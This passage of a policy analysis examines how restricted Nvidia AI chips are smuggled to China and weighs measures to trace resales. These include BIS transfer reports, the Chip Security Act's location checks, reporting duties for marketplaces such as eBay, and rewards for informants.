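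The two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent because both draw on some of the same news investigations. The estimate from sellers also relies on counts from summer 2024, before Nvidia's Blackwell servers were widely available.

### Brokers and websites

Some Chinese companies arrange their own chip smuggling instead of buying from resellers, so a count of sellers misses those chips. Epoch AI's median assumption is that brokers and other resellers handled 82% of the smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 57% to 96%. It scaled up its seller-based estimate to include the chips that didn't go through resellers.

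The 82% can include chips that were never listed on a website, because a broker is anyone who brings a buyer and a supplier together, and large buyers can find one through business contacts. Grunewald and Fist describe a company in eastern China that placed a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s with a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the buyer set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data center to fool Nvidia's inspectors. The servers went to China some weeks later. The account mentions no online listing, but the order would count toward the 82%.

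Even larger flows seem to have bypassed the marketplaces. 정 (2026), in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나*, summarizes a Financial Times investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imported $4.6 billion of products from Aivres in the year starting in December 2024, and the newspaper's sources said many of the chips ended up in China. The sources named a subsidiary of a Chinese games company as a major distributor there. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed and its affiliates in 2025.

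The online sellers may still have handled a significant number of chips. The Journal reported that many of them sold dozens a month. If 70 to 100 sellers each sold three dozen a month, they would have sold about 30,000 to 43,000 in a year. That would be roughly a fifth to a quarter of the 169,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

That is only an illustration. A few vendors with regular orders of 200 or 300 chips would raise the total considerably, while fake listings and traders with several storefronts would lower it. Some of the chips may have changed hands more than once within China. Many of these sellers probably also completed their larger deals privately after buyers found them online, and the website would have no record of those sales.

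### Large and small cases

Epoch AI lists 12 alleged cases in which smugglers diverted chips or chips went missing. Two of them account for most of the total:

| Size of case | Cases | Chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more | 2 | About 130,000 | 82% |
| 400 to 10,000 | 8 | About 28,600 | 18% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 66 | 0.04% |

The individual cases add up to about 158,600 chips, slightly more than Epoch AI's total of 157,000. The two smallest cases involve a Shenzhen merchant with 60 chips and a college student with six.

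The figures for the two largest cases are uncertain. The Super Micro server case accounts for about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of hardware went to a front company, but they specify only $510 million of servers that reached China. Megaspeed accounts for the other 50,000, the difference between the at least 136,000 GPUs it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

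Large schemes are also easier to discover. The order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Few newspapers would investigate a person who carries six cards across a border. When reporters do write about small sellers, they often give no total, so those sales don't appear in lists like Epoch AI's.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two schemes smuggle 50,000 chips each and 2,000 small sellers smuggle 50 each, so half of the 200,000 chips come from small sellers. Investigators discover one of the large schemes and one in a hundred small sellers. They would know of 50,000 chips from the large scheme and 1,000 from the small sellers, so the large scheme would appear to account for 98% of the trade.

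The example doesn't show that small sales make up half the total. Reaching that level would take 2,000 active sellers selling 50 chips each, and the published searches found about 100 sellers at most. Websites could carry a meaningful share of the smuggling without accounting for most of it.

### Chips bought by Chinese universities

Procurement records show small purchases more clearly than listings do, because they name a buyer and usually a supplier and a price. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. In those contracts, universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 per chip.

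The buyers often included the GPUs in large orders for many products, which made the GPUs hard for American regulators to notice. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals. In one contract, a state-owned research institute obtained four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

Some of the 56 chips may not have been smuggled. The four A100s might have entered China before October 2022 and been resold there since. The count is also a minimum, and it excludes private companies, which probably buy far more.

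Universities were still buying restricted models in the autumn of 2026. A procurement result from October 21 lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The price and model can't show whether the two cards arrived legally, but their serial numbers might, if Nvidia or BIS could match them to a licensed shipment.

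## A marketplace reporting duty for AI chip sales: how it would work and what it would miss

The serial number of an H200 in a Chinese university is of little use to BIS unless somebody recorded where the chip went after Nvidia sold it. Several American proposals would make manufacturers, exporters or owners responsible for creating such records. The proposals concentrate on chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, so they would mostly miss a sale like the one between the Texas company and the Virginia firm. Yet a marketplace such as eBay would already have nearly all the information a transfer report needs.

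### Draft section 743.7

Grunewald and Fist have drafted a reporting requirement for transfers that BIS could add to the EAR as section 743.7. It would apply when more than 100 items in one export category, ECCN 4A090, change owner or location within any three-month period, and the change involves a foreign place or a foreign party. The previous owner would have to report the transfer. For each item, they would give BIS the serial number, the product name, the dates of the transfer, and contact details for the new owner and the operator of the new site. They would also say whether the item had been lost, and attach the purchase order if there was one.

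The report would be due by the end of the month after the transfer. A server that left on December 1 might not appear in BIS's records until January 31. The report could still help trace the shipment, though it would arrive too late to stop it.

Grunewald and Fist based the text on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras, and they think BIS could adopt it without new powers or a larger budget. They also think it would add little work for sellers, because large sellers already track most of this information and small distributors sell few enough chips to report them by hand. Foreign distributors would have a reason to comply too, because BIS could put those that didn't on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to stop supplying them.

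Smugglers presumably wouldn't report shipments to China, but reports from law-abiding owners would help investigators identify the last reported buyer. If 200 GPUs turned up in Shenzhen and the last report showed them being sold to a company in Singapore, BIS would know to question that company.

Under the draft's definitions, even moving a server between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location. Gifts and transfers between affiliates count as changes of ownership, but loans and leases don't. A Malaysian company could therefore lease its servers to another firm without anyone having to report it, as long as the servers didn't move.

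BIS would also need to clarify the wording. The general rule covers any change with a foreign side, but the paragraphs on what to report and when the rule starts mention only "exports". A company that resold servers within Malaysia might argue that it had exported nothing. Grunewald and Fist clearly want to include such sales, since they describe the rule as covering exports, reexports and ownership transfers.

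### The limit of 100 items

It is unclear whether an "item" is a GPU or a whole server. The table shows how much depends on the answer.

| Transfers within three months | GPUs | Report if each GPU is an item? | Report if each server is an item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU server, sold from Texas to Virginia | 8 | No | No |
| 13 servers, sent to Malaysia by one company | 104 | Yes | No |
| The same 13 servers, sent by two companies | 56 and 48 | No | No |
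| Single cards, sent abroad at 17 a month | 51 | No | No |
| 100 servers, sent abroad by one company | 800 | Yes | No |

Grunewald and Fist write about AI chips throughout, which suggests that they meant to count GPUs. But *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an early draft of a bill on tracking exported chips, describes category 4A090 as covering "a computer or other product" and puts integrated circuits in a separate category, 3A090. Under that description, one server could count as one item. A company could then send 800 H100s abroad every three months without a report, more than the roughly 760 at which the November rule on renting computing power begins to apply. BIS could avoid this problem by counting GPUs. It could also set the limit in total processing performance, so that a B200 would count for more than an older A100.

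Even if each GPU counts toward the limit, exporters can easily stay under it. The draft has no rule for adding up the shipments of related companies, so a smuggler who controls two shell companies can send seven servers through one and six through the other. An exporter with only one company could move 384 GPUs a year by sending 12 servers every three months.

The low end of Grunewald and Fist's range for a Chinese vendor is 17 chips a month. At that rate, seventy vendors would sell about 14,300 chips a year, and their suppliers could buy all of those chips in other countries in amounts too small to report.

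Lowering the limit would help with exports but not with the Texas server. The draft would not require a report as long as both parties and both addresses are American, even if the Texas company sold the Virginia firm a thousand servers.

### Registering chips at the factory

Convergence Analysis, a research group that evaluates AI policies, proposed a wider system before the 2024 election. Manufacturers would register advanced chips with BIS, and owners would report later transfers. Manufacturer registration would be fairly easy to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market and the government would deal with only two or three companies. A registry starting at the factory could also cover sales within the United States, since BIS would know the first owner of every new chip.

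Convergence Analysis expected a reporting duty to be harder to impose abroad. The United States already required American organizations to report transfers of some military goods, but it had no precedent for requiring reports from two foreign organizations trading only with each other. The group thought the government would need to expand its foreign direct product rules, which apply American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. It also thought allies would object.

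Grunewald and Fist see less of a legal obstacle because they think BIS's existing powers are enough. The November rule partly supports them, because a resale between two Malaysian firms can now require an American license. If BIS can demand a license for a sale, it can presumably demand a report, though allies may still dislike the duty.

Convergence Analysis expected gridlock in Congress to prevent legislation, and it considered on-chip security features unlikely because they would be hard to build and easy to bypass. Both predictions now look doubtful. Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips, possibly through software on the chips, while leaving a central record of owners optional.

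### The Chip Security Act

Those checks come from the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed including it in the annual defense bill, along with other restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the negotiators had not released the final text of this one by December 4.

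The best guide to the Chip Security Act's contents is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't. Commerce would choose the method. The options are inspections, statements by the company that has the chips, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

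The choice would greatly affect small buyers. In Huizenga's 2025 draft, only companies with American headquarters, and their subsidiaries, could vouch for their own chips. A Malaysian firm with one used server would need an inspector or a signal, and sending an inspector for one server is expensive.

BIS would receive a report whenever the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted or there was evidence of tampering. Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The 2025 draft still contains a drafter's question in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?", so Congress seems to have been unsure about this record from the start.

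Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants the record to be mandatory. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, because periodic ones would give a dishonest company time to prepare. Inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly saw nonworking dummies, which suggests the risk is real.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Texas server doesn't leave the country when the Virginia firm buys it. If the firm later exports it openly, the new requirement will apply. If the firm ships it as "computer parts", nobody will set up the mechanism, and BIS won't be alerted when the chips send no signal because it never expected one. With a record of the domestic sale, BIS would at least know that the Virginia firm had eight H100s.

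### What Congress could require of a marketplace

Congress could get that record from the marketplace, and could go further by restricting what the marketplace allows. Suppose again that the Texas company lists its server on eBay, the Virginia firm pays $160,000, and a forwarder takes the server to Malaysia.

The simplest law would ban listings for data-center GPUs, but it would be the least useful for tracing. eBay would reject the listing, and the Texas company would turn to a broker, a forum or a firm that buys retired equipment. BIS would learn nothing about the sale, and investigators could no longer ask eBay for a record of it. Bans on pill presses had much the same effect. Honest sellers would probably get less for their servers, because a dealer has to make a profit on the resale. A seller who wanted to stay on eBay could advertise an "8-way AI server, message for specs", as ivory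 sellers there did with even vaguer descriptions.

Checking identities would keep the sale on the site. eBay already has the seller's bank details, so the new work would be checking who owns the buyer's company, where its ultimate parent is based, and where the server will run. The Virginia firm would probably pass. But if a smuggler used one bank account or identity document for several companies, eBay could connect 13 purchases that looked unrelated to the 13 sellers. A false answer about where the server would run could also help prosecutors prove that the buyer had planned the export. For a business, the check might take an hour. A hobbyist buying one card would have to show a driver's license, as DEA already requires of people who buy pill presses. The easiest way around the check is to pay someone with a clean record to make the purchase.

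eBay could also refuse to publish a listing until the seller had entered a serial number for each GPU. It should keep the numbers private, because counterfeiters would otherwise copy them. A classifieds site could do this as well as eBay can, since it requires only the listing. The operator could spot one number in two advertisements, or a number that an earlier owner had reported stolen, though it would need Nvidia's help to tell whether a number was genuine.

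Typing in a number doesn't prove that the seller has the GPU. Software could provide better evidence. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free tool for managing GPUs, can verify them cryptographically, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A marketplace could ask the seller to run a similar test, but the machine would have to be switched on and working. That would be awkward for someone who had already unplugged a server and impossible for someone selling a broken board for parts. A seller who never named the model would not be asked for a number.

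A report to BIS would do the most to close the gap. Once the Virginia firm had paid, eBay would send BIS the serial numbers, the names of both parties, the price, the date and the delivery address. BIS could compare the report with later export declarations. If the firm declared the eight GPUs, BIS could follow them to Malaysia. If it declared nothing and one of them appeared in Shenzhen, BIS would know who had bought it. eBay should report every sale, not just suspicious ones, because there is usually nothing suspicious about a Virginia firm buying a server. The seller would have little extra work beyond entering the serial numbers.

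But the buyer and seller could meet through the listing and finish the deal by phone, avoiding both eBay's fee and the report. That would break eBay's rules, but it would be legal if only marketplaces had to report. Congress could instead make the owner responsible for reporting every sale and let a marketplace file the report on the owner's behalf. A seller who completed a sale outside eBay would then be legally required to report it themselves.

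Finally, eBay could hold the $160,000 until BIS confirmed that it had received the report, much as DEA confirms pill-press reports with a transaction number. This would give the seller a strong reason to get the details right. An automated confirmation might take a few minutes, but if an official had to review the report, the seller could wait weeks for the money, and people in a hurry would go to brokers instead. BIS would have to build a reliable registry before it could ask marketplaces to do this.

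Only the ban would stop the Virginia firm from receiving the server. Under the other measures, the firm could still send it abroad a week later. If the firm was a shell company, its owner could then dissolve it, leaving investigators with a name on a registration form, a delivery address and a bank account. That is still more than any authority gets from the sale now.

### Listings on Chinese and other foreign sites

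American law can reach a foreign-owned marketplace that serves American customers, as Temu's $2 million settlement showed. But Congress has no practical way to make Taobao or JD report a sale between two people in China or ask for serial numbers. The GPU has usually crossed the border before such a sale, so even a perfect report would come too late to stop the smuggling. Sellers who dislike the rules on eBay could also move to a site in a country that doesn't cooperate with the United States.

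American records could still make Chinese listings more useful to investigators. Grunewald and Fist found many photographs of supposedly smuggled hardware in the listings they collected. If the serial number on a label were readable in one of these photographs, BIS could look up the last registered owner without help from the Chinese site. Sellers would soon learn to cover their labels, and some already swap them. But a buyer paying more than a million dollars for a server may well ask to see the serial number first. A seller who has to show it to buyers risks showing it to an investigator.

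### Whether the records would be worth collecting

Marketplaces are a convenient place to put a reporting duty because a small number of websites could tell sellers about the law as they write their advertisements. Many thousands of people may eventually sell used GPUs, and most of them will never have read the EAR. eBay's experience with night-vision goggles is encouraging, since most sellers complied once they knew the rules.

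The records would also fill a gap in the history of who has owned a chip. Nvidia or a distributor should know who first bought it, and that customer may know who bought it next, but each private sale makes the chip harder to trace, as with guns.

A duty on eBay would not have covered the bulk orders behind most known smuggling, and nearly all the reports would concern people who had done nothing wrong, which is a good reason not to expect too much from it. But small purchases are easier to miss, and Grunewald and Fist point out that buyers in China can combine many small orders into a large cluster. Smugglers will also have more reason to buy used servers if manufacturers become stricter about selling new ones.

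BIS might not be able to use the reports. Its annual budget was $191 million in 2025, including about $55 million for export enforcement, and Grunewald and Fist found that year that it had little capacity to look for evidence of smuggling on its own initiative. Still, a registry needn't be expensive to run if officials mostly consult it after a chip turns up in the wrong place. Checking every sale for anything suspicious would take many more people.

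A reporting duty would also burden honest businesses. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the November rule put "honest customers" who had already passed screening through another layer of compliance. He accepted the delay if it helped get hardware to the right people. An American reseller would have a stronger complaint, because its domestic sales don't need a license.

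This supports an automatic report much more strongly than a ban or a long review. A report takes an honest seller a few minutes and is useful even if smuggling through marketplaces turns out to be rare. A ban would burden honest sellers more without giving BIS any information.

### Section 230, speech and privacy

Section 230 is an ordinary statute, so Congress can pass another law that applies despite it. The INFORM Consumers Act already gives marketplaces duties concerning their sellers. The new law should state that the reporting duty applies "notwithstanding" Section 230, to help avoid long litigation over whether Section 230 blocks it.

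BIS would have a weaker legal position if it acted alone, because an agency's rule can't override a statute. A rule requiring eBay to remove GPU listings would be the most open to challenge, since eBay could raise the objection that defeated the paint-stripper claim. A duty to report completed sales would be easier to defend, because eBay could leave every listing in place.

BIS would probably also need new authority over domestic sales. Grunewald and Fist argue that it can use its existing powers for transfers with a foreign side.

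A ban on advertising the chips could also conflict with the First Amendment. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has allowed limits on truthful advertising for lawful goods only if they directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. A law against advertising any H100 would be hard to defend under that test, because almost every domestic sale is legal. Congress would be safer regulating the sale than the advertisement. A report of who bought what, by contrast, resembles the tax forms and bank reports that companies routinely file.

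In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that banks report large cash transactions, which suggests that routine sales reports would survive a privacy challenge. The government would have more trouble defending a power to search eBay's sales records whenever it liked. In 2015 the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to seek review before they complied. A duty to read users' messages and pass them to BIS would be harder to justify than either routine sales reports or searches of sales records.

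Even a lawful registry would have opponents. Since 1986, Congress has barred the federal government from setting up a national gun registry by regulation, largely because gun owners feared that registration would lead to confiscation. Chip owners could make a milder version of this argument. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that registration would make later restrictions easier, such as a cap on an organization's computing power. A list of names, addresses and serial numbers would also be valuable to thieves and foreign spies. Congress could restrict what officials do with the data, as it restricted marketplaces under the INFORM Act, but it can't guarantee that nobody will steal it.

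### Location checks

Tracking the chip itself would avoid the problem of deals that move off the marketplace. In the method Grunewald and Fist favor, a trusted server sends a query to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometers, because the signal had to go both ways. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive faster than the signal can travel.

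Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell two neighboring data centers apart. The method also doesn't reveal who owns a chip, and a chip that is offline, broken or in storage can't reply.

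The industry has given mixed messages about whether the checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. Nvidia didn't put that in writing or respond when journalists asked for confirmation.

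Nvidia's recent actions fit Foster's account. On November 30 it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs to use the Fleet Intelligence tool to verify where their hardware is. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, though more than 100,000 data-center GPUs already use the tool. The requirement covers cloud companies, so it would not apply to a Malaysian manufacturer that bought one used server for its own work.

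Private resale also complicates location checks. Suppose the Malaysian manufacturer sells its server to a neighbor who doesn't know about the checks, and the server stops responding to them. BIS would contact the manufacturer, which might have no record of the buyer. A transfer report would tell BIS whom to ask next. The Chip Security Act would not require checks on chips that stay in the United States, and extending the checks to them would mean tracking hardware that Americans can lawfully keep wherever they like. For domestic sales, a report seems less intrusive than constant tracking.

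### Support and rewards

Nvidia could give buyers a reason to register by tying support to serial numbers. If it refused repairs, replacement parts and technical help for any GPU whose latest transfer was unregistered, the Virginia firm would want the transfer registered before it paid. This would work for sales through eBay, a forum or a broker, and Nvidia would discover an unregistered transfer when the owner asked for help. It would matter most to companies that run many servers and can't tolerate downtime. But independent repair shops would weaken the incentive, as they already do in China, and an owner who bought a used card without expecting support would lose little.

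Congress could also pay people to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from April 2025, would fund rewards from violators' penalties. It is modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for financial crimes, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalty and has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Grunewald and Fist. They want foreigners to be eligible too, since most violations probably happen abroad. They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

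Rewards for tips suit large schemes, where warehouse workers, accountants and drivers all know something and the penalties are big enough to share with an informant. In a private sale of one server, the only people who know may be the buyer and the forwarder. Grunewald and Fist also suggest paying rewards only for violations worth at least $1 million, so that BIS doesn't get too many trivial tips. The largest civil penalty for the $160,000 server would be about $370,000, so a forwarder's clerk who reported it leaving for Malaysia without a license would probably get no reward.
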